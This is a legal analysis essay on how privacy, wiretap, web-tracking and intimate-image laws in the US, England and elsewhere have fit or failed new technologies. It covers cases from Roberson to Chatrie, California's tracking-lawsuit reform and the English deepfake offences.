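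The state had already created one, a 2024 law that makes it a felony to use a deepfake, a realistic synthetic image or recording of a real person, to embarrass, defame or otherwise harm the person it depicts. That is a different wrong from Kramer's, whose main victims were the voters who heard the call. A second New Hampshire law from the same year comes closer, because it requires a disclosure on deepfakes of candidates distributed within 90 days of an election.

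## How did privacy law absorb cameras, wiretaps and web tracking?

Fraud victims usually lose money or property, which courts had protected for centuries. When cameras became quick and portable in the 1880s, people photographed by strangers suffered a harm less familiar to courts. American judges eventually drew on older cases to create a new civil claim for them. Legislatures passed separate statutes against wiretapping and, later, against disclosing what films people rented. Private plaintiffs now sue ordinary websites under those statutes, which few of the legislators who passed them can have expected.

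### Claims that judges made

Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, proposed a legal right to privacy in *The Right to Privacy* (1890), a law review article that complained of gossip columns and "instantaneous photographs". While photography was slow, people had to sit for their portraits, and a court could hold that the photographer had implicitly agreed not to sell extra copies. Faster cameras let photographers take pictures secretly, without any such agreement. Warren and Brandeis wanted a principle that did not depend on an agreement, and they found it in rulings that stopped people publishing other people's private letters and drawings. Judges had usually said these rulings protected property, but Warren and Brandeis argued that the courts must really have been protecting a right "to be let alone", because even the writer of a worthless letter could stop its publication.

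New York's highest court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). A flour company had printed a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a teenager, on about 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The majority found no precedent for her claim, feared a flood of lawsuits, and pointed out that the legislature could create a remedy.

The legislature did so the next year. Its statute made it both a misdemeanour and grounds for a civil suit to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. This covered Roberson's complaint but little else. In *Foster v. Svenson* (2015), a photographer had photographed families inside their Manhattan flats with a telephoto lens, then exhibited and sold the pictures. A New York appeals court was troubled by this but held that the families had no claim, because the pictures were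 art and not advertising or trade.

Georgia's Supreme Court accepted a general right of privacy in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), where an insurer had put an artist's photograph in a newspaper advertisement beside a testimonial for a policy he had never bought. Most states eventually followed Georgia, and because the right was general, judges could apply it to new devices. In 1964 New Hampshire's highest court let a couple sue their landlord for hiding a microphone in their bedroom, although no statute gave them a claim.

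By 1960 American courts had decided more than 300 privacy cases. The law professor William Prosser sorted them into four wrongs: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light, and using someone's name or likeness for gain. An influential summary of American law adopted the list in 1977, and courts came to treat it as complete.

Neil Richards and Daniel Solove argued in *Prosser's Privacy Law* (2010) that Prosser gave the privacy claim order and respectability but stunted its growth. His four categories do suit newspapers better than databases. Publicising private facts generally means telling the public at large, so a company that sells a person's browsing history to one buyer does not commit that wrong. Intrusion has to be highly offensive, which is hard to show when almost every website does the same thing. But Prosser was describing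 decided cases, and later judges chose not to add to his categories.

English courts took much longer. In 1990 a journalist and a photographer from the *Sunday Sport* entered the hospital room of the actor Gorden Kaye, who was recovering from a severe head injury, and "interviewed" him. The Court of Appeal held in *Kaye v Robertson*, reported in 1991, that English law had no right to privacy. Of Kaye's other claims, only malicious falsehood succeeded, because the paper meant to suggest falsely that he had consented, which could lower the price he might get for his story. The judges could therefore stop the paper from claiming he had consented, but not from publishing the story. This protected Kaye's commercial interests, although his real complaint was that strangers had come to his bedside.

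The House of Lords found a better way to protect privacy in *Campbell v MGN* (2004), after the Human Rights Act 1998 had brought the European right to respect for private life into British law. The *Daily Mirror* had published details of the model Naomi Campbell's treatment at Narcotics Anonymous, with photographs of her outside a meeting. Breach of confidence had traditionally protected information that one person entrusted to another, and Campbell had entrusted nothing to the *Mirror*. The Lords no longer required such a relationship. They asked whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, weighed it against the paper's freedom of expression, and found for her by three votes to two. In 2015, in a case about Google's tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser, the Court of Appeal accepted that misuse of private information was a civil wrong separate from breach of confidence.

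### Wiretaps, email and location records

When the police use a new device, American courts have to decide whether its use counts as a "search", because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that the police need a warrant. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had listened to a Seattle bootlegger's calls for months by tapping telephone wires outside his property. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search, because the agents had not entered his premises or taken anything physical. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented and predicted that the government would one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without removing them from the drawer.

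The ruling made cases depend on tiny physical differences, even when the people inside had lost the same privacy. In 1942 the court allowed agents to hold a listening device against an office wall without a warrant, but in 1961 it objected when officers pushed a microphone through a wall until it touched a heating duct.

The court abandoned this approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth. It held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Courts still use the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion, which is whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

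Congress followed with the Wiretap Act of 1968, which made it a crime for anyone, not just officials, to intercept a telephone call or private conversation without a participant's consent. It also set strict conditions for police wiretaps and let victims sue. But it defined interception as acquiring a message by ear, so it did not protect data passing between computers. Congress extended protection to that data with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which also set rules for stored messages.

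One of those rules became outdated as email storage grew. The police needed a warrant to read an email stored for 180 days or less, but could get an older one with a subpoena or a more easily obtained court order. This made some sense in 1986, when storage was expensive and people normally downloaded their mail, so a message left on a provider's computer for six months looked abandoned. Once providers offered almost unlimited storage, people kept years of letters, photographs and medical correspondence there, and most of it received the weaker protection.

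The main fix came from a federal appeals court, which held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. Federal prosecutors later adopted that as their practice. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove the 180-day rule from the statute, but the bill died in the Senate.

The 1986 Act also let investigators get records about a customer, as opposed to the contents of messages, without showing probable cause. The FBI used this power to collect 127 days of location records for the phone of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that collecting these records was a search. The government had relied on the "third-party doctrine", under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a business, such as the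 numbers they dial. The majority declined to extend the doctrine to a record of nearly everywhere a person had been.

*Carpenter* did not decide what rule applies when the police want only a couple of hours of data. The court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its users' Location History for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first produced anonymous data. The police narrowed the list, asked for a wider two-hour record of the remaining phones, narrowed the list again, and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

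On 29 June 2026 the court held that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It logged a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 times in *Carpenter*, and could place it within 20 metres and on a particular floor. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter and that users had chosen to switch the service on. Kagan replied that constitutional protection does not require the police to have taken a minimum amount of data, and that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on without disclosing in the prompt how often it would record them.

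Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the *Katz* test, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) notes. Three justices dissented. The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court.

Courts have thus applied the *Katz* test, with its wording unchanged, to both a telephone booth and Google's servers, while the 180-day rule became obsolete within a generation. But the test gives the police and the public little guidance until a court has ruled on each technology. The appeals court in *Chatrie* had split evenly on whether there had been a search. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Google had moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

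### A video rental law meets the web

In 1987 a video shop clerk gave a Washington reporter a list of 146 films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Bipartisan outrage led Congress to pass the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The Act forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose what an identifiable customer has watched. Customers can sue for $2,500 per violation, which Knisely links to many class actions (*US Supreme Court to Decide Who Qualifies as a Consumer*).

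The Video Privacy Protection Act covers businesses that deal in video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", and courts have used those words to apply it to streaming. The recent lawsuits mostly concern tracking pixels. A pixel is code on a web page that makes the visitor's browser report to another company, such as Meta, which page is open. If the page has a video and the report includes the visitor's Facebook identifier, Meta may learn which video that person watched.

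Michael Salazar signed up for a newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news site that Paramount owned, and watched videos there. He says Paramount told Facebook what he watched without his consent. The Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) covers a "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider, and the question is whether a newsletter counts as one of those goods or services. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* explains that the appeals court ruled against Salazar because the newsletter was not audiovisual. Two appeals courts take that view and two disagree.

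At the Supreme Court hearing on 14 October 2026, Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply get consent or "stop selling people's private information". Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower court judges had rejected such a literal reading. In *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, Ford (2026) thought the justices favoured Salazar's side, but the Court has not yet ruled.

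Salazar alleges that a company disclosed what he watched, which is close to the harm that Congress had in mind. But whether he signed up for a newsletter has almost nothing to do with that harm. The Act also draws an odd line between video and text. A site can tell Facebook about every article on depression that a visitor reads without violating the Act, and may become liable only if it adds a video.

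Even if Salazar wins, many viewers may still have no remedy. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York held that the Act covers only information that would let an ordinary person identify the viewer. A Facebook ID number embedded in lines of code did not qualify, although Facebook could instantly match it to a name.

### California's telephone law

The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 is broader. Although it is a criminal statute, anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, even if they suffered no loss. *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a reform bill, describes the litigation that followed.

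Section 631 of the Act punishes anyone who reads the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. A website's operator is a party to its communications with visitors and cannot eavesdrop on them, so plaintiffs argue that a tracking company eavesdropped and the operator helped. In a case about Meta's pixel on hospital websites, a federal judge treated web addresses containing words like "colitis" as contents, because they showed what a patient had asked about.

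Some judges have refused to stretch the section this far. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for an eating disorder clinic because Meta had not read the data while it was in transit. He called the Act's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to start again. The same year, Judge Jay Bybee of the federal appeals court wrote that California had updated the Act for cordless and mobile phones but had not updated section 631 for the internet. He said judges should not make that change themselves.

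Plaintiffs found it easier to sue under section 638.51, which California added in 2015. It forbids anyone to use a "pen register" without a court order. A pen register was originally a machine that recorded the numbers a telephone dialled but not the conversation. Legislators were thinking about its use by the police, but they defined it as any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". In 2023 a federal judge held that software could be such a process. Another ruled in 2024 that a website might break the law by installing trackers that sent visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify their internet connections, to other companies.

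Most federal judges in California agreed, but most state trial judges did not. One state judge objected that the plaintiff was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website". The Assembly committee thought both readings reasonable but preferred the federal judges' reading, because courts had applied the similar federal law to email before California copied it. That is a fair reading of the text, but it means that a legislature trying to regulate police surveillance accidentally made it a crime to use common advertising software.

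### What $5,000 per violation adds up to

Suppose a hospital's website sends tracking data about 100,000 Californians to an advertising company, and each person visits once. At $5,000 per violation, the hospital could owe $500 million. If each person visited three times and a court counted every visit as a violation, it could owe $1.5 billion. Under the video law, 100,000 people who each watched one video could together claim $250 million. If the hospital put its chance of losing the $500 million case at one in twenty, its expected loss would be $25 million, so it would make sense to settle for several million.

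Class members rarely receive such sums. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business-backed sponsor of the reform bill, cited an analysis of 64 healthcare class actions in which lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67 each, about a third of one per cent of $5,000.

The UK Supreme Court blocked similar litigation in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), which also concerned the tracking of Safari users. Richard Lloyd sought a uniform sum for each of more than four million people, about £3 billion in total at the suggested £750 each. The court held that the data protection statute required proof of damage or distress for each person. The statute set no fixed sum, so the claim was not worth pursuing.

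### AI tools as eavesdroppers

Plaintiffs have also used section 631 against companies that supply AI systems to answer customers' calls. *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* (Cotter, 2026) discusses two rulings from 2025. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers complained that Google's software had listened to, transcribed and analysed their calls to other businesses. Google replied that it only supplied a tool, like a tape recorder. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer complained about a voice assistant that took orders for restaurants such as Domino's.

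Both judges let the claims go ahead under a "capability test", under which a supplier can be liable if it was able to use the conversation for its own purposes. Google's terms allowed such use if the business customer consented, and ConverseNow's privacy policy mentioned improving its products. Other courts use an "extension test", which makes a supplier liable only if it actually used the contents for itself.

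The claims fit the 1967 Act better than those about IP addresses, because the callers were having real conversations and may not have known that another company could keep them. But the capability test can make a supplier liable for something it never did. It also gives a supplier a strong reason to promise in its contracts that it will not train its models on customers' calls, which is probably more useful than most of the settlements.

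### Massachusetts says no

Massachusetts passed its own wiretap law in 1968, and in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (October 2024) its highest court refused to apply it to web tracking. Kathleen Vita had looked up doctors, symptoms and procedures on two hospitals' websites, and alleged that the hospitals had shared her browsing with third parties for advertising. The court had to decide whether browsing a website was a "communication". The Network for Public Health Law's *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* reports that the judges found the word ambiguous and turned to the legislative history, which concerned conversations and messages between people.

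Maatman, Riley and colleagues point out in *Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts Orders Dismissal Of Wiretap Claim* that the court applied the rule of lenity even though Vita was suing for money and nobody faced prison. This makes sense, because the same sentence of the statute defines both the crime and the civil claim. If Vita had won, the hospitals' staff could in principle have been criminals too. The vote was 5–1, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The US Chamber of Commerce had warned of "crippling and virtually unlimited liability".

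A drawback of the ruling is that searching a hospital's website for a cancer specialist may reveal as much as telephoning to ask for one, yet the wiretap law clearly protects only the telephone call. The court left it to the legislature to remove that difference.

### Why private plaintiffs go further than prosecutors

Prosecutors gain little from reading a statute as broadly as possible. They have limited staff, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and might struggle to explain to voters why they had charged a local business for using cookies on its website. Lawyers who bring class actions usually take a share of what defendants pay, so broader readings can earn them more. Fixed damages also spare them from having to prove how much harm the loss of privacy caused, which is the hardest part of a privacy case.

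The Alliance for Legal Fairness says that lawsuits under the California Act grew from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later, and that the Attorney General has never enforced the Act against online activity. The defendants included a bakery and the Sacramento Food Bank. The Alliance wanted the law changed, which is a reason for some caution about its counts, but counting errors could not explain such a large difference between private and public enforcement.

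Weak interpretations of the law also persist because cases settle. At the start of a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and a defendant who loses at that stage often settles rather than continuing. When the Assembly committee wrote its analysis in mid-2026, no California appeals court had published a ruling on whether the pen register law applied to software, so trial judges kept issuing contradictory rulings.

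Still, private lawsuits have exposed serious wrongs that prosecutors did not pursue. Flo, a period and pregnancy tracking app, had promised to keep its users' health information private, but Meta's software passed information they entered to Meta. In 2025 a jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded users' confidential communications without consent, violating section 632 of the California Act. That section protects only communications that people can reasonably expect to be confidential, which excludes most claims about routine tracking.

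California's legislature kept that section and limited lawsuits over pen registers. The original bill, SB 690, would have exempted nearly all commercial tracking from the 1967 Act, but the Assembly committee narrowed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 30 September 2026. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs can no longer sue over pen registers on websites and apps, and that the change also applies to pending claims filed within the two years before the law takes effect. Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*, objects that a reform sold as relief for small businesses also shields large technology companies.

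The amendment changes who can enforce the law but not what it forbids. As the federal judges read the law, a website owner who installs an ordinary tracker without consent still commits a crime, and depends on the Attorney General not to prosecute. American security researchers depend on prosecutors in a similar way under the Justice Department's hacking policy. The legislature could instead have narrowed the definition of a pen register, which would have given website owners a rule to follow.

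Plaintiffs' lawyers are already turning to section 631, the federal Wiretap Act and fraud claims, according to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026). Some of the new suits concern cookie banners, which many companies added to avoid claims under the 1967 Act. The plaintiffs allege that they clicked "reject" and the site tracked them anyway. These claims have mostly survived early challenges. They have a sounder basis than the pen register cases because a company that breaks its promise about tracking has misled its visitors, whatever technology it used.

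## What happened when legislatures wrote an offence for each kind of intimate image abuse?

California's legislators worded their 1967 eavesdropping law so broadly that plaintiffs could use it against advertising software half a century later. Legislators dealing with intimate images usually wrote much narrower laws. They made it a crime to take, share or fake a sexual picture in one way, then wrote another offence when people found a different way. Parliament has done this for England and Wales in eight Acts since 2003, so intimate images are the clearest test of legislating one technique at a time.

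### Upskirting

In August 2010 two passengers on Boston's trolleys reported a man who was pointing his phone camera up women's skirts. The next day the transit police put a female officer in a dress on a trolley, and Michael Robertson held his phone two or three feet from her for about a minute. Prosecutors charged him under a 2004 "Peeping Tom" law against secretly photographing a person "who is nude or partially nude" where that person could reasonably expect privacy.

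Massachusetts law defined partial nudity as the "exposure" of certain parts of the body, and prosecutors argued that the camera exposed them. In *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* (2014), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected this argument, holding that the law protected a *person* who was partially nude, and that a woman in a skirt is dressed, whatever she has on underneath. The judges thought it "eminently reasonable" for a passenger to expect that strangers will not photograph up her skirt, but the law did not address that expectation.

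The drafters of the 2004 Massachusetts law had described the victim too narrowly, as somebody undressed. Slaw's *Massachusetts’ Peeping Tom Statute Decision* (2014), a blog post on the ruling, predicted that laws against "yesterday's mischiefs" would increasingly fit new technology badly, but the device was not the difficulty here, because the law already named cellular devices. By the time of the ruling, Florida and New York had laws against filming under clothing, and Massachusetts legislators had seen bills on the subject the year before.

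Legislators passed a ban the day after the ruling, the ABA Journal reported, and the governor signed it within days. A man later convicted under the ban lost his appeal, in which he argued that legislators had clearly meant it to apply in public places but had failed to say so (FindLaw's *Commonwealth v. Valdeir Aguiar Do Nascimento*).

English prosecutors had a similar problem, because the voyeurism offence covered only people doing something private in a place where they could expect privacy. They stretched the old common-law offence of outraging public decency, which punishes lewd or disgusting acts in public. In *R v Hamilton* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a barrister who had filmed up women's skirts in supermarkets with a camera hidden in a rucksack. Nobody had noticed the filming, but the court held that it was enough that two people present could have seen it.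 That rule suits an offence meant to protect the public from disgusting sights, but it is unrelated to the harm to the woman, which is the same if she is alone with the photographer on a staircase.

Parliament made upskirting a specific offence in the Voyeurism (Offences) Act 2019, after a campaign by Gina Martin, whom a man had photographed in this way at a music festival. The number of possible onlookers no longer mattered, but prosecutors had to prove that the offender wanted sexual gratification or meant to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim.

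### Eight Acts in 23 years

The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) called the existing offences a "patchwork" and listed the gaps between them. The table includes those gaps and continues to 2026.

| Year | Act | Gap it closed | Gap it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Sexual Offences Act | Filming a private act for sexual gratification | Victims in public places; other motives |
| 2015 | Criminal Justice and Courts Act | Sharing a private sexual image to cause distress | Sharing for any other reason; threats; deepfakes |
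| 2019 | Voyeurism (Offences) Act | Upskirting for gratification, or to humiliate, alarm or distress | Pictures down a woman's top; other motives |
| 2021 | Domestic Abuse Act | Threatening to share a private sexual image to cause distress | Threats with other motives; deepfakes |
| 2022 | Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act | Filming a woman breastfeeding | Most other pictures down a woman's top |
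| 2023 | Online Safety Act | Sharing or threatening to share for any reason, including deepfakes | Taking real pictures; making fake ones |
| 2025 | Data (Use and Access) Act | Making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Supplying the tools |
| 2026 | Crime and Policing Act | Supplying the tools; taking pictures for any reason; copying disappearing pictures; sharing semen-defaced images | Degrading images that are not intimate |

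The 2015 offence was aimed at "revenge porn", typically a man posting pictures of a former girlfriend. It worked well for that case but missed others. A man who showed the same pictures to his friends to impress them did not commit the offence, because he had not meant to distress her. Nor did the offence cover posting a deepfake, even with intent to cause distress, because the Act excluded pictures that became sexual only through alteration.

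The 2025 Act shows that a gap in the law can stay open after Parliament has voted to close it. The Act became law in June 2025, but the offences of making and requesting fake images did not take effect until ministers chose a date. Early in 2026 there was an outcry over people using Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to make sexualised versions of real people's photographs. According to *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, critics had already accused the government of delay, and the Grok controversy prompted it to act. On 15 January a minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), which brought the offences into force on 6 February.

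### The 2026 Act

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant supplied it for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to make such images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

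An app that exists to undress people in photographs clearly falls within this offence. A general image model is harder to judge, because it can produce such pictures but its developer may supply it for many other uses. A jury would have to decide what a reasonable person would think, and a developer with good filters could rely on the defence. The offence's wording should last better than that of most earlier offences, because it depends on the tool's purpose rather than how the tool works. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on it.

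Even so, Parliament wrote a separate offence in the same Act for tools that generate child abuse images. That offence also covers possession, carries up to five years in prison, and has different defences. A company whose model could produce both kinds of image would have to check two sets of rules.

Other parts of the Act are much more closely tied to particular techniques. One new offence covers disappearing pictures, like those on Snapchat. The recipient commits it by making a lasting copy without consent, but only if the sender shared the picture in a way that limited viewing time and prevented forwarding (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*). If a woman sends an ordinary picture message and asks her boyfriend to delete it after looking, he does not commit this offence by keeping it, although he has betrayed her trust in much the same way. A developer could also take an app's users outside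 the offence by adding a forward button.

Another offence covers sharing a picture of someone that has, or appears to have, semen on or near it. It does not cover other bodily fluids.

The same schedule creates a general offence of taking an intimate picture without consent, whatever the motive, and repeals the part of the 2019 upskirting offence on recording. Parliament thus decided to replace one of its technique-specific offences after seven years, while adding new ones. The schedule was still not in force in late July 2026, four years after the Law Commission recommended the general offence. The official factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists only one measure on chatbots, a power for ministers to make regulations.

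### The case for one offence based on consent

The Law Commission had two main objections to offences that require a particular motive. First, people take and share intimate pictures for many reasons, including jokes, money, status and trading them for other pictures, and the victim suffers whatever the reason. Second, someone could admit to sharing a picture without consent and still escape prosecution because nobody could prove why they did it.

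It therefore proposed a "base" offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The maximum sentence would be six months. More serious offences, with maximums of two or three years, would apply to people who acted for sexual gratification, meant to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, or threatened to share an intimate image. More than 300 respondents to its consultation supported an offence that did not depend on motive.

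To limit this broad offence, the Commission excluded ordinary family photographs of small children, pictures of people who are voluntarily naked in public with no reasonable expectation of privacy, and pictures already public with the subject's consent. It also proposed a defence of reasonable excuse, which the defendant would have to prove.

Hacking law also depends on permission, which caused trouble once owners could attach conditions that hardly anyone read. Consent is a safer basis for an intimate image offence, because the offence covers only a narrow class of pictures and the consent must come from the person pictured. Few people need to read any terms to know whether that person agreed to let them share the picture.

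But even if Parliament had enacted the Commission's scheme in full in 2022, it would still have needed some of the later laws. The scheme covered sharing deepfakes, photographing down a woman's top, and taking intimate pictures whatever the motive. The Commission also considered offences for making a deepfake, copying a disappearing picture and sharing a semen-defaced image, but advised against all three.

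Its reasons were serious. It thought most of the harm from a fake image came from sharing it or threatening to share it. It feared that an offence of keeping pictures would catch people who had forgotten where their old files were. It thought semen images were violating, but said they revealed the offender's sexuality and did not show the victim in an intimate way. Parliament later disagreed, at least in part, on each point.

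New technology therefore only partly explains why Parliament kept legislating. The Commission knew about deepfakes, and its report mentioned a website for digitally stripping women that had received 38 million hits in eight months of 2021. Parliament also changed its view of what should be a crime, and better drafting in 2022 would not have prevented that.

A general offence must also define "intimate", and people can humiliate someone with pictures that fall outside any definition. The Commission declined to include pictures that only some religious groups consider intimate, such as one of a woman without her usual head covering, because that would make the boundary uncertain. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (December 2026) asked about ordinary photographs reposted with degrading comments, pictures taken with smart glasses, and avatars. Some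 of that conduct is cruel, but an offence covering degrading comments on photographs of clothed people would raise the same free-speech problems as stalking laws based on distress.

### The case for separate offences

Separate offences make it clearer what the law forbids. Someone who reads that it is a crime to film under another person's clothing can tell whether the rule applies without asking a lawyer. Separate offences can also be easier for police and prosecutors to use, because they can match a complaint to a named crime. This advantage is smaller when each offence has its own motive requirement and its own definition of the image, as the English ones did.

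The best argument for separate offences is that a conviction publicly condemns the offender and should describe what he did. Lawyers call this *fair labelling*. A conviction for outraging public decency records that a man offended onlookers, whereas a conviction for upskirting records what he did to the woman. In the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), ministers made a similar argument for the semen offence, which they said would send perpetrators a clear message.

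The argument justifies replacing an old offence that fits badly, but it does not show that every technique needs its own offence. "Taking an intimate image without consent" is quite an accurate label for upskirting, and it would be equally accurate for filming someone in a shower with a hidden camera. Semen images are a better candidate for a separate offence, because the general definition of an intimate image does not cover them.

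### Other countries

Congress covered both real and fake pictures in the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and the offence does not apply to matters of public concern. The Law Commission had rejected any requirement to prove harm because such a requirement would burden victims and obstruct prosecutions, but American legislators also had to consider the First Amendment.

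The American offence does not cover making a fake image without sharing it. A fake counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real picture, so a crude one may fall outside the Act. The Act also requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a valid request, a limit Britain adopted in 2026.

Italy took a different approach in September 2025. Its new offence punishes anyone who causes unjust damage to a person by distributing, without consent, images, video or voices falsified or altered with AI that could mislead people into thinking they are genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison. The material need not be sexual, so the offence can cover a cloned voice or a fake video of someone taking a bribe. But it applies only to fakes made with AI, so it does not cover distributing an equally convincing fake made by hand in an image editor.

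In October 2026 William Hamish Yeates became the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law, for making and distributing explicit AI images of a teenage girl. He avoided jail after the judge found "no malicious motive", according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). The Australian offence does not require malice, so his motive affected his sentence but not his guilt. The Law Commission's scheme would also have allowed a person with no cruel purpose to be convicted but punished less severely.

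### Few charges

Police in England and Wales recorded at least 28,201 reports under the 2015 offence between April 2015 and December 2021, according to figures cited by the Law Commission. Prosecutors started roughly 460 cases a year under it in the late 2010s. In 2025/26, with several more offences available, there were 569 charges for image-based abuse. The counts of cases and charges do not measure quite the same thing, but a decade of new offences seems to have produced no great increase in prosecutions. Over the same decade, referrals to the national Revenge Porn Helpline rose more than fortyfold, to almost 25,000 in 2025.

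In October 2026, the campaign group #NotYourPorn and two legal organisations submitted a *Super-complaint*, a formal complaint about the police. It found that only 4.5 per cent of cases across 39 forces led to a charge in 2025, and that in some forces the rate had fallen since the 2023 Act. The rate may have fallen partly because more victims were reporting. But several forces had brought only one charge all year under the main sharing offence, which by then required no proof of motive.

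The survivors who gave evidence to the campaign may not be typical, since people with bad experiences have more reason to respond, but their accounts are specific. Some said officers had not examined suspects' devices, and some had to ask friends or relatives to screenshot the pictures as evidence. One woman said the police made her feel that "it wasn't even a crime". Parliament had created the offences partly to make clear that this conduct was criminal, but some of the officers enforcing them apparently had not understood this.

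Identifying the offender can be harder still. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several investigations into images made with Grok have stalled because police could not identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people abroad. Police would face the same obstacles whether the law had one general offence or many specific ones.

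## Why did some of these laws last and others fail?

Most laws written for new kinds of harm have eventually needed repair, though few legislatures have returned to a subject as often as Parliament returned to intimate images. The table ranks nineteen of these laws by how long they lasted, measured from enactment to the first ruling, official report or amendment that exposed a serious misfit. Choosing that moment takes some judgement.

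| Law | Element that carried the technology | Years to first serious failure | Misfit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mail fraud statute, 1872 | Use of the mail | About 100 | Too broad | Supreme Court rulings from 1987 |
| German computer fraud offence, 1986 | Influencing data processing | 38 | Too narrow | None yet |
| US rules on stored email, 1986 | Age of the message | 24 | Too narrow | Court ruling; text unchanged |
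| CFAA, 1986 | Authorization | 22 | Too broad | Supreme Court ruling; prosecutors' policy |
| Fraud Act, 2006 | False representation, including to a machine | None in 20 | Possibly too broad | None |
| US Wiretap Act, 1968 | Acquiring a message by ear | 18 | Too narrow | Amended in 1986 |
| CMA access offence, 1990 | Authorization | 15 | Too broad | None yet; defence promised |
| CMA modification offence, 1990 | Changing a computer's contents | About 15 | Too narrow | Replaced in 2006 |
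| Protection from Harassment Act, 1997 | None; any course of conduct | 15 | Too narrow | Stalking offences added in 2012 |
| US vehicle theft Act, 1919 | "Vehicle" | 12 | Too narrow | Patches in 1945 and 2006 |
| Massachusetts "Peeping Tom" law, 2004 | Photographing a partially nude person | 10 | Too narrow | Patched within days |
| German electricity offence, 1900 | Improper conductor | 8 | Too narrow, later too broad | None |
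| California pen register law, 2015 | "Device or process" | 8 | Too broad | Limits on private lawsuits in 2026 |
| English offence of sharing private sexual images, 2015 | Sharing an unaltered image to cause distress | 7 | Too narrow | Replaced in 2023 |
| English deception offences, 1968 | Deceiving a person | 4 | Too narrow | Patched in 1996; replaced in 2006 |
| US federal stalking law, 1996 | Travel | 4 | Too narrow, later too broad | Five amendments |
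| Albany County cyberbullying law, 2010 | Any electronic or mechanical communication | 4 | Too broad | Struck down |
| California stalking law, 1990 | None; credible threat | 3 | Too narrow | Later amendments |
| English upskirting offence, 2019 | Recording with a listed motive | 3 | Too narrow | Partly replaced by the 2026 Act |

Technical change explains only some of these failures. The ten laws that failed within twelve years all failed over machines or behaviour that already existed when they were drafted. Congress knew about aeroplanes in 1919 and telephones in 1996. Britain had plenty of vending machines in 1968, and websites were full of trackers in 2015. Later inventions and habits contributed more to the failure of laws that lasted longer. Cheap storage made the email rules obsolete, and Congress wrote the CFAA before there were public websites.

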